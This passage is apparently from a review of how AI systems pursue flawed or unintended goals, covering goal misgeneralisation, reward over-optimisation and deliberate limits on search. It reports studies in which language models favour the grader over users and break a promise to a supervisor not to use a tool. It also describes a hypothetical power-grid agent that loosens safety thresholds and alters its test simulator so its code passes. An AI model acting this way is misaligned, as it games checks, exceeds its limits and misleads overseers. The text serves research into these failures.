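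Even so, the flawed simulators helped on average. Across 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. On some tasks, though, more candidates made the results worse. The robot's success rate at handing over a soda, for example, fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. That task had only ten runs per setting, and the researchers singled it out because it showed a strong effect.

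### Learned policies that pursue the wrong goal

A learned policy can pursue an unintended goal even when its training reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training.

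Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident, 55.5% of the time according to a later replication in *CoinRun* (2023), which found that a normally trained agent collected the coin barely more often.

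A proof of optimality on the training levels would not have helped, because running to the right and seeking the coin earned the same reward there, so both could be optimal. The difference appeared only in levels not covered in training. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, but the researchers could do this only because they knew which two goals the agent might confuse.

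An agent's goals can be quite consistent even when they differ from what its designers wanted. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. A model that gave each object a single score for how much an agent valued it predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of new pairs. Agents trained on one goal and then another often kept some preference for the first, even when the second stage no longer rewarded it. Testing a policy only on its latest task could therefore miss goals left over from earlier training.

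Language models may learn to pursue a high score from the grader that judges their answers in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares the developer's aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two kinds of model apart by changing what the model believes.

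In one experiment, two copies of a model are trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other's, these preferences are swapped. If each copy tends to write in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is favouring the grader over the users.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their preferences among the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

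The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when these preferences were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

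The change during training is stronger evidence than the result for any single model. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but in three of the four tests it found that the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The rise during o3's training was also unclear in some of the coding tests. Because the o3 versions had no safety training, the results do not show how the released model behaves. The paper cites a related finding by Anthropic that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, internally distinguishes between environments that are easier and harder to exploit for reward, and that this distinction grew during training.

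### When stronger optimisation does more harm

A planner that comes closer to the optimum for its stated reward can serve its designers less well. In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested agents of different strengths on nine flawed rewards in four environments. The stronger agents often earned more of the stated reward and less of the true one. In a traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge self-driving cars onto a motorway, while larger ones stopped them on the slip road, which held up the cars behind but kept the motorway traffic moving fast.

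Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already analysed objectives that leave out something people value. Suppose a van owner has 100 hours a month to divide between deliveries and maintenance, and values x hours of deliveries and y hours of maintenance at ln x + ln y. Her planner's objective counts only deliveries.

| Hours on deliveries | Hours on maintenance | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
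| 20 | 80 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

More deliveries make the owner better off up to 50 hours and worse off beyond that, and the value falls without limit as maintenance approaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising *any* incomplete objective for long enough makes the overall value arbitrarily low. One condition is that the omitted features compete with the stated ones for limited resources. If maintenance took no time away from deliveries, leaving it out of the objective would do no harm in this example.

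*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes would tend to cause a catastrophe. In its example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An agent that acted at random would probably do little damage, because it would struggle to get any change accepted. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a catastrophe as undoing the benefits of past human activity, which is much worse than failing to add to them.

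Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. D is larger when good outcomes are rarer. For each outcome, the best chance an agent could have of bringing it about is averaged over the possible environments, and p is the highest of these averages. If D is 4 and p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. They expect the real requirement to be vastly larger.

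The amount of information required depends on how well judgements about one outcome carry over to others. The basic theorem assumes they do not carry over at all. An extended version sorts outcomes into groups of equal value, and p then refers to the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, but their calculation assumes that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable in any given environment. A group such as "the grid runs normally" could instead include some attainable outcome in almost every environment, in which case p would be close to 1 and the required information could be modest.

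In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues asked when a stated reward is safe to optimise, meaning that a policy with a higher expected stated reward never has a lower expected true reward. If the agent can choose any policy, this holds only in trivial cases, such as when one of the rewards is constant. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that non-trivial safe pairs of rewards exist if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies.

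The kind of grading error matters too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training language models with imperfect graders, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning. Training tends to stall or collapse when the grader accepts certain bad answers and the model can learn to produce them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives an example in which 150 training steps against an overly lenient grader lowered a model's true score from 0.731 to 0.667, while the grader scored it at 0.940. The same amount of training against an exact grader raised the true score to 0.871.

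*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner's reward model is biased, a more accurate world model lets the planner pursue the wrong goal more competently. Narrowing the model gap or the optimisation gap can therefore make the specification gap more harmful.

### Limiting optimisation on purpose

If the danger comes from optimising a flawed objective too hard, designers can limit the search. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some objective and some limited amount of optimisation together do better than an agent that knows nothing, however little information the designer provides. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem does not give a way to find the right amount of optimisation or show how large the benefit would be.

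Bakshi and Bose derive a more practical rule. Suppose a planner compares N plans and divides its weight equally among the k with the highest scores. If the evaluator's errors across the N plans have a standard deviation of σ, the true gain over random choice can fall short of the apparent gain by at most

σ · √(N/k − 1)

If scores are measured in units of their own standard deviation and σ is 0.5, the best of 256 plans has an apparent gain of about 2.8. The possible shortfall is 0.5 × 16 = 8, so the true gain could be as low as −5.2. The best 64 plans have a smaller apparent gain, about 1.27, but a possible shortfall of only 0.87, so choosing among them at random guarantees a gain of at least 0.4. If the errors vary as much as the scores, no way of weighting the plans guarantees a gain, and the safest choice is to ignore the scores.

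The rule requires an estimate of σ for the plans that the planner is comparing. Bakshi and Bose estimated it from how many of 100 pairs of these plans the evaluator ranked correctly. With this limit on its search, the robot opened the drawer in every run. However, its return with the evaluator trained on simulated labels was 840, less than the 898 it achieved without a planner. With the evaluator trained on human labels, the rule never allowed any search. The limit also reduced the benefit of search on the window task, where searching harder would have helped.

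These tests ranked the 100 pairs by true returns, which would not be possible on a real robot. When a researcher ranked the pairs by eye, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. The evaluator had been trained on the same researcher's labels, so the check could not reveal mistakes that the evaluator and the researcher shared.

Khattar and colleagues tried a simpler limit. Their planner chose among candidates at random, with higher probabilities for better scores, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. For one kind of simulator error, this raised safe completion with 75 candidates from 48.7% to 53.0%. Too much randomness removed most of the benefit of search, and no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

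The right limit also depends on how much is known about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the starting policy is then at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K limits how far the policy may move from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow 5.4σ. Raising K above ln(1 + 2pM) cannot raise this ceiling, and it risks letting the policy exploit errors in the learned reward.

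All these methods deliberately reopen the optimisation gap, so they lose some of the benefit when the evaluation is right. Improving the evaluation where the planner uses it can avoid this loss. In a further test on the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose kept the total at 500 simulated labels but used half of them on the planner's own attempts. They also used five evaluators and penalised plans on which the evaluators disagreed. Hard search then opened the drawer in all 10 runs, with an average return of 975, higher than the imitation policy's 898.
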